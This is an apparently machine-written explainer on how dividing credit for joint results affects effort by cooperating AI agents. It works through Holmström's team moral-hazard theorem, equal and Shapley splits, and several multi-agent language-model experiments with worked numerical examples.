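# How splitting credit for team results makes cooperating AI agents underinvest

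## Team value, effort and credit

Groups of AI agents now often work on one task together. For example, one agent writes code while another tests it, or several search for the same answer and report what they find. Somebody has to decide how the joint result counts for each agent. Economists who study human firms call this problem moral hazard in teams. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, has a related problem called credit assignment, which means working out whose actions produced a shared result. Both problems bear on why an agent that receives only its own portion of a joint result may do less than the team needs.

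*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) has language models play a text game in which two agents each choose from a list of options with stated payoffs. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can look up which one. An agent that does so gives up a small job that would have earned it a reward of its own, and the answer is useful to it only as a warning to pass on. The team succeeds only if both agents choose their best safe option.

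At Malenfant's standard prices, a query leaves agent 2 worse off by 0.45, because the query costs 0.10 and the job it loses would have paid 0.35. In one version of the game, a scripted partner does everything else correctly, so agent 2's query alone decides whether the team succeeds. Success is worth 1.00 to the two agents together, so the query leaves the pair 0.55 better off. Whether agent 2 benefits depends on its share of the 1.00. With a 40% share, it would give up 0.45 to receive 0.40, so it would do better not to query.

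*Team value*, or V, is the worth of the joint result to the whole team, here the 1.00. *Effort* is any costly contribution to team value. *Private cost* is what effort costs the agent that makes it, including any individual reward the agent gives up, which is why agent 2's private cost is 0.45 and not 0.10. *Efficient effort* means the effort levels that make team value minus the sum of all private costs as large as possible, and *underinvestment* means effort below those levels. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the economist Bengt Holmström's model, calls this difference the surplus:

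S(a) = x(a) − Σ vᵢ(aᵢ)

Here x is the team's output, aᵢ is agent i's effort and vᵢ is the cost of that effort to agent i. Payments between members do not appear in the formula, because moving 0.10 from one agent to the other changes who is better off but not the surplus. Efficiency therefore determines how much each agent should do, but not who should receive the proceeds. More work is not always efficient. For example, a message that repeats an earlier one uses tokens and adds nothing.

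Economists predict what agents will do by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In Malenfant's two-agent game, with the value of success split evenly, each agent earns 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both keep to their local jobs. If both are at their local jobs, neither gains by switching alone. The agent that switches pays for a query, and the team still fails because nobody has looked up that agent's own hazard. At the standard query price, mutual querying and mutual local work are both equilibria. Once a query costs more than 0.15, mutual querying is no longer an equilibrium, even though the pair would still do better by querying at any price below 0.30.

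The value of one agent's effort usually depends on what the others do. Efforts are *complements* if each raises the value of the others and *substitutes* if each lowers it. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four small language models on one task of each kind. In the first task, every agent holds a private number, and the team succeeds if any member submits the complete sorted list. If two agents keep their numbers to themselves, nobody can complete the list, even if the others send theirs. In the second task, the agents search a branching maze, and the team succeeds if any of them reaches the exit. If each agent searches independently and has a 50% chance of reaching it, the first agent gives the team a 50% chance of success, the second adds 25 percentage points and the third adds only 12.5.

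*Incentive Design with Spillovers* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2024) considers a manager who changes one worker's contract so that he works harder. Colleagues whose efforts complement his then have more reason to work, while those whose efforts substitute for his have a reason to free-ride, that is, to contribute little while benefiting from his work.

### What effort costs an AI agent

Some language models, including Anthropic's Claude models, have an effort setting. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes five levels that govern how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) a model spends on its reasoning, its answers and its calls to outside tools. The page suggests the lowest level for simple work, such as that of subagents, and warns that at this level Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when its agent prompt is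 long. A skipped check may be underinvestment, or it may be efficient if the check's value to the team would not have justified the tokens.

Generating tokens takes money, computing power and time. Jha and colleagues include token use in the reward. A team that fails receives nothing, and a team that succeeds receives 1 minus a penalty, which rises to 0.25 if the team uses its entire token allowance. One agent of four that uses its whole allowance therefore reduces a successful team's reward by 0.0625. All four agents receive the same reward, so the agent that used its whole allowance loses no more than the others.

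Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to run as a small firm, with a chief executive agent and up to eight specialists. They set a deadline and counted only the reward the firm earned before it. Planning and messaging use up time that could have gone into the task. Time affects the score in no other way, so two firms with equal earnings at the deadline score the same even if one finished early.

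Then there is forgone reward, the 0.35 in Malenfant's game, which was the larger part of the private cost.

Most people dislike at least some of their work, which gives them a reason to limit their effort. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that AI agents have no such inherent dislike and that designers can, in principle, write reward functions that rule out shirking. On that view, an AI agent's reasons to limit its effort come largely from its designers or owners, who may meter its tokens, set deadlines or reward a competing job. That makes the problem look easier to solve than it is among people. But Hadfield and Koh also caution that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is in fact optimising. A calculation of what an agent gains from effort predicts the behaviour of an agent that follows its reward, and experiments are needed to test whether a given model does.

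### Two meanings of an agent's share

An agent's "attributable share" of a result can mean either a portion of the total or the agent's *marginal contribution*, which is team value with the agent minus team value without it. These two amounts can differ greatly.

Suppose three agents build a data pipeline worth 90 that fails if any one of them is missing. An equal split gives each agent 30. Each agent's marginal contribution is 90, so the three contributions sum to 270, three times what the team produced. Now suppose the three agents hunt for the same bug, any of them would find it alone, and the fix is worth 90. An equal split still gives each agent 30, but each agent's marginal contribution is zero.

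The difference matters once an agent has something else to do. If a pipeline builder is offered a separate job that pays 40, a portion of 30 leads it to take the job and the team loses 90, whereas a reward equal to its marginal contribution keeps it on the team. If a bug hunter is offered a job that pays 10, a portion of 30 keeps it on a search that would succeed without it, whereas a reward equal to its marginal contribution lets it leave. Portions can thus produce too little effort or too much, depending on how the agents' work combines. Marginal contributions also have a problem, because they are calculated with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. If all three bug hunters left at once, nobody would find the bug, although once two have left, the last one's marginal contribution is 90.

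The same contrast holds when an agent decides whether to work slightly harder, weighing the extra effort against the change in its reward. An agent whose reward is a fixed 30% of team value receives 30% of what the extra effort adds, while one whose reward is its marginal contribution receives all of it. This is because team value without the agent does not change when the agent works harder.

A rule gives *fractional credit* if it divides the team's value into shares that add up to the whole. Difference rewards, which *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes as reflecting an agent's marginal contribution to the team, need not add up to the team's value. Shapley credit is both marginal and fractional, because it averages an agent's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the team could have assembled, and these averages sum to the team's value.

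### Credit as payment and credit as a training signal

Whether credits have to add up depends on what the credit is. If agents pay each other, the credits must add up, because one agent receives only what another pays. *History Matters* (2026) describes two simple learning agents that take turns choosing whether to help the other or do nothing. Without payments, both learned over 5,000 episodes to do nothing. In another run, each agent started with a balance of one unit and could transfer it under a contract that obliged the recipient to help. Agent B learned to pay its unit on agent A's turns, and agent A helped. The payment came out of B's balance, so B could not have paid more than one unit.

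Payments like these must be funded. *Budget balance* requires the credits handed out to add up exactly to team value, and Border includes it in the definition of a sharing rule. Holmström proved in 1982 that, under standard assumptions, no budget-balanced rule based on output alone makes efficient effort an equilibrium.

Credit can also be a number that a training algorithm uses to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. Zarov and colleagues compute one such number for the whole firm and apply it, undivided, to every token that any of its agents produced. With nine agents, the firm's result counts in full for each one. Crediting one agent leaves no less credit for the others, because the number can be copied.

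Dividing a team's reward among its agents may have no effect on training. Jha and colleagues have eight separate teams attempt each problem, then adjust each team's reward by subtracting the average of the eight and dividing by their standard deviation. Cutting all eight rewards to a quarter gives the same result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula. Division matters when it applies to only part of the reward. If each agent received a quarter of the value of success but the full penalty for its own tokens, the penalty would weigh more heavily relative to success, and training would push towards using fewer tokens.

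The designer of a training signal can therefore choose whether the agents' credits add up to the team's value. They must add up when agents use credit to buy something scarce, such as compute from a common pool, or when the agents belong to different owners who expect money. Hadfield and Koh note that current AI agents typically optimise narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and ask what form of money or record-keeping would let such agents compensate one another.

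Giving every agent the full team reward still leaves an information problem. In a run with thousands of steps, the one careful check that saved the project receives the same reward as every idle remark. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that under uniform credit, the signal for any single decision gets harder to tell from noise as the run gets longer. The argument is informal, with no proof or rate, and Zarov and colleagues did get improvements from such a uniform signal. Still, Zhang's argument means that low effort in a trained agent has two possible causes. The agent's reward may include too little of what its effort adds, which better measurement will not fix. Or the reward may include all of it, but the training signal is too noisy to show it, and then a larger share will not help.

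### An example with two agents

A small model makes it possible to compare credit rules on equal terms. Two agents choose efforts e1 and e2, and team value is

V = e1 + e2 + g·e1·e2

Each agent bears a private cost equal to half the square of its effort, e1²/2 or e2²/2. An agent working alone produces output equal to its effort, e. The number g measures how the two efforts interact. They are complements when g is above zero, as when careful testing is worth more on carefully written code, and substitutes when g is below zero. Dasaratha and colleagues use the same cost and the same form for team value, a sum of individual efforts plus products of pairs, but they consider only complements.

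Cost rises with the square of effort, so each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. This is a simplification, because tokens have a flat price, but it fits an agent that gives up its least valuable alternative work first.

To find efficient effort, take team value minus both costs:

e1 + e2 + g·e1·e2 − e1²/2 − e2²/2

A little more effort from agent 1 changes this at the rate 1 + g·e2 − e1. At the maximum that rate is zero, so e1 = 1 + g·e2, and by the same reasoning e2 = 1 + g·e1. The two conditions hold together only if the efforts are equal, which gives e = 1 + g·e and hence

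e = 1/(1 − g)

This works for g between −1 and 1. When g is 1 or more, no effort level is best, because the agents can raise the surplus without limit by working harder together.

With g = 0.5, each agent should exert 2 units of effort. Team value is then 2 + 2 + 0.5·2·2 = 6, each agent's cost is 2, and the net gain is 2. At that point, a little more effort from either agent increases both value and cost at the same rate, 1 + 0.5·2 = 2.

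| g | Efficient effort of each agent | Team value | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

An agent with no teammate would do best at an effort of 1, for a net gain of 0.5. Partners should each put in more than 1 if their work is complementary and less if it overlaps.

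## Why splitting a team's value lowers each agent's effort

A farmer who grows 10% more wheat at the going price takes in 10% more money, so the market pays him for what he added. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) contrasted this farmer with two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. The weight they load in a day does not show how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz called this *team production*, meaning that the joint product is not the sum of the members' separate products. In the two-agent model above, any nonzero g makes the work team production, because the term g·e1·e2 cannot be credited to either agent alone.

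An employer can look for clues, such as how many cigarette breaks a man takes or whether the load tilts towards his side. But Alchian and Demsetz argued that a team will watch its members only until more watching would cost more than it saves. Some slack therefore remains. A man who takes a longer break enjoys all of the break and bears only part of the lost output. Replacing him does not help much, because his replacement will also bear only part of any loss he causes.

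Alchian and Demsetz thought that lawyers would be harder to supervise than dock workers, because watching a lawyer work reveals little about what he is thinking. A supervisor who directed a case in detail would also have to prepare much of it himself. AI agents are probably more like the lawyers, because a full transcript records every step an agent took but not what each step was worth to the team.

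### Holmström's theorem

Alchian and Demsetz traced shirking to the cost of measuring what each person does. For his 1982 theorem, Holmström assumed that effort is hidden and asked whether some way of dividing the output could make up for it.

In Border's presentation, two or more agents each choose an effort that the others cannot observe. Team value V rises smoothly with every agent's effort and has no random component. Each agent's cost also rises smoothly with its effort. Agents value reward linearly, so an extra 0.10 is worth the same to an agent however much it already has. Efficient effort is above zero for every agent and leaves a positive surplus. A budget-balanced sharing rule pays agent i an amount sᵢ(V) that depends only on team value, and it may fine some agents to pay others. By the theorem, no such rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium.

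If the sharing rule is smooth, the proof takes four steps.

1. At the efficient efforts, a little more effort from agent i adds exactly as much value as it costs: ∂V/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ), where cᵢ is agent i's private cost and cᵢ′ is the rate at which that cost rises.
2. Agent i cares about sᵢ(V) − cᵢ(eᵢ). If the efficient efforts are an equilibrium, agent i cannot gain by changing its effort slightly, so sᵢ′(V)·∂V/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ). Here sᵢ′(V) is the agent's marginal share, the part of one more unit of team value that goes to agent i.
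3. Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(V) = 1. Every agent must receive the whole of any additional value.
4. The payments always add up to V, so when V rises by one unit the payments rise by one unit in total, and the marginal shares add up to 1. Step 3 requires them to add up to n, the number of agents. With two or more agents, that is impossible.

This argument does not depend on the size of an agent's total payment. A large fixed sum does not increase effort, since the agent receives it whether it works or not. *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) compares joint output to a partly public good, because a partner is entitled to his share whatever he contributed.

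Each agent in the model puts in too little effort even though it knows exactly what its effort adds to team value, so noise isn't the cause. Better information about effort could help only if it let whoever sets the payments use a different rule.

Border calls the four-step argument a "fake proof" because it assumes that the sharing rule has a slope. A designer might choose a rule with a jump, under which everyone loses heavily as soon as output falls below a target. The full proof covers such rules by considering a small drop in team value. Any one agent could cause that drop by easing off, and because payments depend only on V, they would be the same whichever agent did it. To deter this, every agent's payment must fall by at least as much as that agent would save by easing off. Near the efficient point, effort changes value and cost at the same rate, so each agent would save almost the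 whole amount of the drop. Total payments would therefore have to fall by about n times the drop, but under budget balance they can fall by only the drop itself.

In the two-agent model with g = 0.5, either agent can lower team value from its efficient level of 6 to 5.99 by cutting its effort from 2 to 1.995, which saves it just under 0.01. To deter both agents, the rule must take nearly 0.02 from them in total when only 0.01 of value is lost. The difference, nearly 0.01, would have to go to someone outside the team, so economists have proposed group penalties and outside monitors.

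### How much an equal split loses

Suppose the two agents split team value equally and g is 0.5. Agent 1 then chooses e1 to maximise

½(e1 + e2 + 0.5·e1·e2) − e1²/2

Agent 1's best choice is e1 = ½(1 + 0.5·e2), and agent 2's is e2 = ½(1 + 0.5·e1). Solving these together gives an effort of 2/3 for each agent. Team value is then 14/9 and the two costs sum to 4/9, so the net gain is 10/9, or about 56% of the net gain of 2 that the agents could have achieved.

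Each agent receives half of the team value but exerts only a third of the efficient effort, because each also responds to the other's lower effort. If agent 2 stayed at the efficient effort of 2, agent 1 would choose 1. Agent 2's best reply to that is 0.75, agent 1's best reply to 0.75 is about 0.69, and the two efforts settle at 2/3. Alchian and Demsetz likewise noted in a footnote that where inputs raise one another's productivity, one person's shirking makes everybody else's work worth less. An equal split keeps 75% of the possible gain when the efforts do not interact (g = 0), and 84% when they are substitutes with g = −0.5, because each agent's slack then makes the other's effort more valuable.

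The loss also grows with the size of the team. Take n agents whose efforts simply add up, each with the same cost of e²/2. Efficient effort is 1 for each agent, which gives a net gain of n/2. Under an equal split, an agent receives 1/n of what it adds, so it chooses an effort of 1/n. Team value is then n × 1/n = 1, total cost is 1/(2n), and the net gain is 1 − 1/(2n). Dividing this by n/2 gives the fraction of the efficient gain that the team keeps:

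(2n − 1)/n²

| Agents | Effort of each | Team value | Net gain | Efficient net gain | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | 19% |

Ten agents that split the proceeds equally produce no more in total than one agent that keeps everything it makes. Net gain rises from 0.50 to 0.95 only because ten small efforts subtract less from it than one large effort does.

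These percentages depend on how steeply costs rise. If each agent's cost were e³/3, efficient effort would still be 1, but four agents on an equal split would each exert 0.5 and together achieve 69% of the efficient gain. When costs rise more steeply, cutting an agent's share reduces its effort less.

When the team's output is a simple sum, each agent has a separate product that somebody could in principle measure, so this is not team production in Alchian and Demsetz's sense. Rewarding each agent for its own measured product would balance the budget and restore full effort. The loss in the table arises because each agent's reward depends only on the total.

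Alchian and Demsetz expected profit sharing to suit small teams, and they observed that it was largely confined to partnerships with few active members. But Legros reported that large law firms were becoming the norm by the late 1980s and were more profitable than small ones, though less stable. He took the survival of partnerships as a sign that the theory, applied on its own, predicts more inefficiency than there is. The model leaves out that partners deal with each other repeatedly and can put pressure on a colleague who slacks. A team of AI agents assembled for a single task may have neither repeated dealings nor peer pressure, so it may be closer to the model than a law firm is.

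### Why other splits do no better

An equal split is one of many budget-balanced rules. A designer could also pay bonuses above a target, give one agent a larger percentage as output grows, or have agents swap shares at some threshold. Iwata proved in *Team production and constant share* that if a set of efforts is an equilibrium under any budget-balanced rule, it is also an equilibrium under some rule with fixed percentages, so the more complex rules don't make new outcomes possible.

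The fixed percentage for each agent is the ratio of its marginal cost to its marginal product:

θᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ) / (∂V/∂eᵢ)

An agent has no reason to change its effort when its share of any additional value equals the ratio of its marginal cost to its marginal product. Budget balance requires these ratios to add up to 1. In the running example, each agent's marginal cost equals its effort, and its marginal product is 1 plus half the other's effort. At efforts of 2/3, each ratio is (2/3)/(4/3), or one half, so the two add up to 1. At efforts of 1, each ratio is 1/1.5 and the two add up to 1.33, so even this modest improvement would require the rule to hand out 133% of any additional value. Efficiency needs a ratio of 1 for every agent, which would require the rule to hand out 200%. Holmström's theorem follows because a budget-balanced rule can't do this.

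Iwata's explanation is that a rule can distribute only a fixed total of incentive. If a bonus makes one agent's pay rise faster at some level of output, the others' pay must rise more slowly there, by the same amount in total.

Because of this result, we only need to check fixed percentages to find the best that any budget-balanced rule can do. In the running example, the equal split gives the largest net gain, 1.11. A 70/30 split gives 1.01, and giving everything to one agent gives 0.5, because the other then does nothing.

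Iwata assumes that output is smooth and concave, meaning that additional effort never becomes more productive as effort grows. The running example breaks that assumption when both efforts rise together, but it meets the weaker condition that the proof uses, that each agent has a single best effort level given the other's effort. The result also covers only agents that choose a definite effort level rather than randomizing. Legros and Matthews (1993) showed that smooth partnerships can come close to full efficiency if one partner takes an inefficient action with a small probability. How close they can come depends on how large a loss the partners can bear.

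### When a small share does no harm

A smaller share of the team's value lowers an agent's effort only if something else in its calculation, such as the cost of effort, stays at full size. Scaling the agent's whole reward by a positive constant does not change its best choice of effort, because the effort that maximises V − c (value minus cost) also maximises a tenth of V − c. In Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), a single agent that keeps a fraction α of its output works until one more unit of effort costs it α. If the cost shrank in the same proportion as the share, α would cancel out.

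In Malenfant's game, for example, agent 2 would not make its query with a 40% share, because the query costs it 0.45 and its share of success is worth only 0.40. If the operator also pays only 40% of the usual rate for the job that agent 2 gives up, the agent forgoes 0.14 instead of 0.35, and the query's total cost falls to 0.24. Its share of success is still worth 0.40, so it now gains by making the query.

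Holmström reaches the same conclusion for people in his lecture. He considers an employee who divides his time between selling, which his firm can measure perfectly, and looking after the firm's reputation, which it can measure only badly. If each hour spent on one is taken from the other, and the firm needs both, it must reward both equally strongly at the margin. It can do this by paying more for reputation or less for sales. Paying less for sales may make a human employee work less overall. This may matter little for an AI agent whose effort is limited only by a fixed amount of time or compute, because the agent only has to decide where its effort goes.

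An operator can also reduce each agent's private cost by pooling costs across the team. Suppose the team refunds every agent's recorded costs out of V and divides the remaining surplus in fixed shares. Each agent then does best when the surplus is largest, however small its share. In the running example with g = 0.5, each agent would exert an effort of 2 and receive a refund of 2 plus half of the remaining surplus of 2. The payments add up to the team value of 6. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem, which covers rules based on output alone, because this rule also uses recorded costs.

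The shared reward that Jha and colleagues used in training has a similar form, because its token penalty covers the whole team. Token use is easy to log, but a forgone reward or a lost opportunity elsewhere is not, and an agent bears the full cost of anything left unrecorded. An agent that could overstate its costs would also gain by doing so. Alchian and Demsetz noticed that sharecroppers and some shop tenants share gross output, rather than profit, with the landlord, and wrote that they could not specify what difference it made. One difference is that a tenant who shares gross output still bears the full cost of his own effort.

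### Tasks an agent either does or skips

The theorem assumes that an agent can slightly reduce its effort, but many tasks do not allow that. For example, an agent either runs the test suite or does not. In such cases, a modest share of the team's value can be enough to get the agent to do the work.

*Fair Team Contracts* (2025) gives an example in which two agents each decide whether to work on a project, at a cost of 0.05 each. The first agent's effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, and the second's raises it by 25. If success is worth 1, the first agent will work for a share of at least 0.05/0.5, or 10%, and the second for at least 0.05/0.25, or 20%. Both will therefore work for a total of 30% of the value, and an equal split of the whole gives each agent more than its minimum. The cheapest contract that gets both to work gives the larger share to the agent that adds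 less, which the paper uses to illustrate why a designer might care about fairness as well as effort.

An agent that can only do a task or skip it will do it only if its share of the team's value is at least its private cost divided by the value the task adds. When n agents split the value equally, each gets 1/n, so a task must add at least n times its cost to the agent doing it. Tasks that add less go undone, even when they add more value than they cost.

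Suppose four agents each decide whether to run a check that adds 3 to team value. An equal split gives each agent 0.75 for its own check. If a check takes effort worth 0.70, every agent runs it and the team loses nothing. If it takes effort worth 1, no agent runs it, and the team forgoes a net gain of 8 (12 in value minus 4 in effort).

No budget-balanced rule based on output alone would rescue the more expensive checks. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, restates the exact condition, which Legros and Matthews had found. Consider any lower output y that a single agent could have caused. Efficient effort is sustainable only if

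y − Σ vᵢ(aᵢ(y)) ≤ y* − Σ vᵢ(aᵢ*)

The right-hand side is the efficient surplus. On the left, vᵢ(aᵢ(y)) is the cost agent i would bear if it had caused the drop to y. With four checks that cost 1 each, the efficient surplus is 12 − 4 = 8. One missing check leaves an output of 9, and an agent that skipped its check would bear no cost, so the left-hand side is 9 and the condition fails. If each check costs 0.70 instead, the surplus is 9.2 and the condition holds. Miller also notes that the condition always fails when output and costs are smooth and the efficient efforts can be adjusted slightly in either direction, which recovers Holmström's theorem.

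The four agents are stuck because their checks are identical, so an output that is 3 short doesn't show who skipped a check. Suppose instead that there are two agents, and agent 1's check adds 3 while agent 2's adds 2. An output of 2 means that agent 1 skipped its check, and an output of 3 means that agent 2 did. The rule can then pay each agent what its own check added, and the payments still add up to the total. Legros and Matthews found that teams with a finite list of possible actions can usually reach full efficiency, because two different lapses rarely produce the same output. This works only if the result is finely graded. If the team's work either passes or fails, every failure looks the same, as it does to the employer in *Fair Team Contracts*.

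Legros and Matthews found another exception, in production where the lowest effort determines the result. Let team value be twice the smaller of two efforts, with each agent's cost again e²/2. The efficient efforts are 1 each, for a team value of 2 and a net gain of 1. Under an equal split, an agent that reduces its effort below 1 loses one unit of reward for each unit of effort it saves. This equals its marginal cost at an effort of 1, so it has no reason to do less. The equal split therefore loses nothing in this extreme case, although it performed worse with moderate complements. Raising the team's value requires more effort from both agents, so at the efficient point the added value covers the sum of their marginal costs, and half of it is enough to cover each agent's. The agents can still fail to reach the efficient outcome. If both exert 0.5, neither gains by working harder alone, because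 the other's effort still limits the team's value.

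## Shapley credit and other rules that divide a fixed total

Holmström's theorem covers rules that depend on output alone. If a designer can also estimate what smaller groups of the same agents would have produced, they can divide the total according to what each agent adds. The best-known way to do this is Shapley credit, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

An agent's Shapley credit is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join the team:

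φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C of the other agents, including the empty group. v(C) is the value group C would produce by itself, |C| is the number of agents in it, and n is the size of the team. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of C join before agent i.

With two agents there are only two orders, so agent 1's credit is

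φ₁ = ½ v({1}) + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

If a coder would produce 20 alone, a tester would produce 10 alone, and together they produce 50, the coder's Shapley credit is ½ × 20 + ½ × (50 − 10) = 30 and the tester's is ½ × 10 + ½ × (50 − 20) = 20.

As Han, Wooldridge and colleagues explain in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020), this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

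- Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to every group receive the same credit.
- Efficiency: the credits add up to the team's value.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Linearity: if a team does two projects, an agent's credit for both is the sum of its credits for each.

"Efficiency" here means that the agents' credits add up to the team's total (budget balance), not that agents put in the efficient amount of effort. None of the four conditions concerns effort, so they don't establish whether Shapley credit gives agents a reason to put in enough effort.

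The calculation also needs a value for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups in a team of n agents. Most of these groups never work by themselves, so somebody has to rerun the task without certain agents or estimate the result. Even when all the values are known, the direct calculation is slow. In a problem about where to place facilities, it took Han and colleagues 0.28 seconds for 10 players and more than nine minutes for 20, although a shortcut specific to that problem cut the time to a fraction of a second.

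### The reward for extra effort

Agent i's effort doesn't change the value of groups without it, so its reward for a little more effort is the average effect of that effort across all the groups it might have joined. Efficient effort requires a reward equal to the effect in the full team. The average is too low when efforts are complements, because extra effort then has its largest effect in the full team, and too high when they are substitutes, because the effect there is then smallest.

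In the two-agent model, agent 1 would produce e1 alone and adds e1 + g·e1·e2 if agent 2 is already there. Its credit is the average of the two:

φ₁ = e1 + ½·g·e1·e2

One more unit of effort earns agent 1 a reward of 1 + ½·g·e2, while the team gains 1 + g·e2. Agent 1 works until its marginal cost, e1, equals this reward. Agent 2 does the same, so each chooses an effort of 1/(1 − g/2).

With g = 0.5, each agent exerts 4/3 instead of the efficient 2. Team value is 32/9 and costs total 16/9, so the net gain is 16/9, or 89% of the maximum of 2. With g = −0.5, each agent exerts 0.8 when 2/3 would be efficient, so both overinvest.

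| g | Efficient effort | Effort under equal split | Gain kept | Effort under Shapley credit | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 84% | 0.80 | 96% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 56% | 1.33 | 89% |

Shapley credit does better than an equal split in all three cases because it uses more information. At g = 0 it gives each agent its own product. Noise does not cause the shortfall at g = 0.5 under either rule.

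The same reasoning works for larger teams. If some part of the team's value needs k particular agents, each of them has a 1/k chance of being the last of the k to join, so each receives 1/k of that part. An agent therefore receives all of what it could have produced alone, half of what needs it and one other agent, and a third of what needs it and two others. If the team produces nothing unless all n agents take part, each receives 1/n of the total and 1/n of whatever its extra effort adds, as under an equal split. In the earlier example, Shapley credit would therefore do nothing to keep the pipeline builders on their team.

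The maze task of Jha and colleagues shows how overinvestment arises. If three agents each make one of the 50% searches described earlier, and success is worth 1, the third search adds only 0.125 to the team's expected value. But each agent's Shapley credit is the average of what the three searches add, about 0.29. If a search costs 0.20, all three agents will search, although the team would do better with two.

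### Investing before the bargain

Shapley division can also describe how people split gains they bargain over after investing. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, used it this way to explain when a transaction should take place inside a firm and when between firms.

In Hart and Moore's model, people first invest in their own skills and knowledge, each at a private cost. No contract can reward these investments directly, because a court could not verify them. Later, everyone bargains without friction, carries out the most valuable plan available, and divides the gains by Shapley value. Hart and Moore also assume that an investment has a higher marginal return when the investor works with more colleagues and more assets. People underinvest because their reward averages the investment's return over groups of different sizes, including smaller groups where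 it is worth less than in the full group.

Asset ownership matters because it determines what each group could produce without the others. Suppose an engineer can spend effort e, at a cost of e²/2, learning to use a machine. This raises output by e, but only if the engineer has the machine. An engineer who owns it keeps all of the extra output and chooses an effort of 1. If someone else owns it, the engineer can produce nothing alone, receives half of the gain and chooses an effort of ½. If two other people must both agree before anyone can use the machine, the engineer's share and effort both fall to a third. An AI agent that adapts its methods to another company's tool is in a similar position if the company can renegotiate access afterwards.

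Hart and Moore point out that a firm's owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the entire firm. Ownership therefore affects employees' incentives as well as owners'.

These conclusions depend on the assumptions. In *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach to the Theory of the Firm*, Schmitz adds hidden effort after the investments and finds that a person may then invest more when the other party owns the asset. In *Theory of firm scope*, Hart and Holmstrom (2002) note that taking assets away from someone can also improve that person's investment if it discourages attempts to grab a larger share.

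### Shapley payments between language-model agents

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make self-interested language-model agents cooperate through payments of this kind. Before acting, each agent judges whether its plan would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers a payment accordingly. After the task, each agent estimates its contribution, and the agents negotiate a final settlement.

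Hua and colleagues use an escape room as their introductory example. One agent must pull a lever, losing 1, so that the other can go through a door and collect 10. Hua and colleagues argue that selfish agents would do nothing. They divide the net gain of 9 by Shapley value, so the agent at the door gives 5.5 to the agent at the lever and each ends up with 4.5.

The listed payoffs describe a milder problem than certain failure. Each agent must go to either the door or the lever. An agent at the lever receives −1, and both agents receive −1 if they both go to the door. When one agent is at the lever and the other is at the door, the agent at the lever would receive −1 whether it stayed or moved, so cooperation is already an equilibrium without any payment. Both agents going to the door is also an equilibrium. The payment is still useful because it makes pulling the lever strictly worthwhile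 and removes the equilibrium in which both go to the door.

The example also assumes that both agents know the cost of pulling the lever. The payment of 5.5 refunds the cost of 1 and adds half of the remaining 9, much like the pooling of recorded costs in the previous section. Suppose instead that the cost is private and the agents can divide only the 10, so the agent at the lever receives 5. If pulling costs it 6 and staying out costs it nothing, it will not pull, although pulling would leave the pair 4 better off.

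Another problem is that the paper's formula for the final settlement computes a difference reward instead of Shapley credit. Shapley credit averages an agent's contributions to many different groups, but this formula uses the agent's contribution to the full team in every term. The weights add up to 1, so the result equals that one contribution. In the escape room, neither agent can gain anything alone, so each would claim the whole 9, and the agents would have to reconcile claims totaling 18 with a gain of 9.

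In experiments with DeepSeek-v3, agents consistently failed the escape room when they could not negotiate, and ordinary negotiation worked only some of the time. Adding the judgement about helping or harming others led the agents to cooperate, but the first to reach an agreement could end up with much more. Adding the final settlement as well brought the payoffs close to an even split.

Hua and colleagues also had four agents fight a boss in a role-playing game. Casting a fireball earned an agent 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attacks earned 0.5. Agents using ordinary negotiation favoured attacking and neglected to draw the boss's attacks. Agents using the full procedure shared that job and performed better. The payments may have caused the difference, but the procedure also tells agents to consider how their actions affect others, and no experiment tested that instruction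 without payments.

A third test used ChatDev, a simulated software company. Hua and colleagues compared each role's reward with a score based on lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. In a project to build a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer received 25% of the reward but scored 5% to 12%, while the programmer also received 25% but scored 31% to 47%. The comparison assesses how fairly the reward was divided and does not measure whether the payments increased anyone's effort.

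### How much value division can lose

The two-agent model gives exact losses for one kind of team. For broader classes of teams, computer scientists calculate the *price of anarchy*, the best attainable value divided by the value of the worst equilibrium. If it is 2, self-interested agents can lose up to half of the attainable value in equilibrium.

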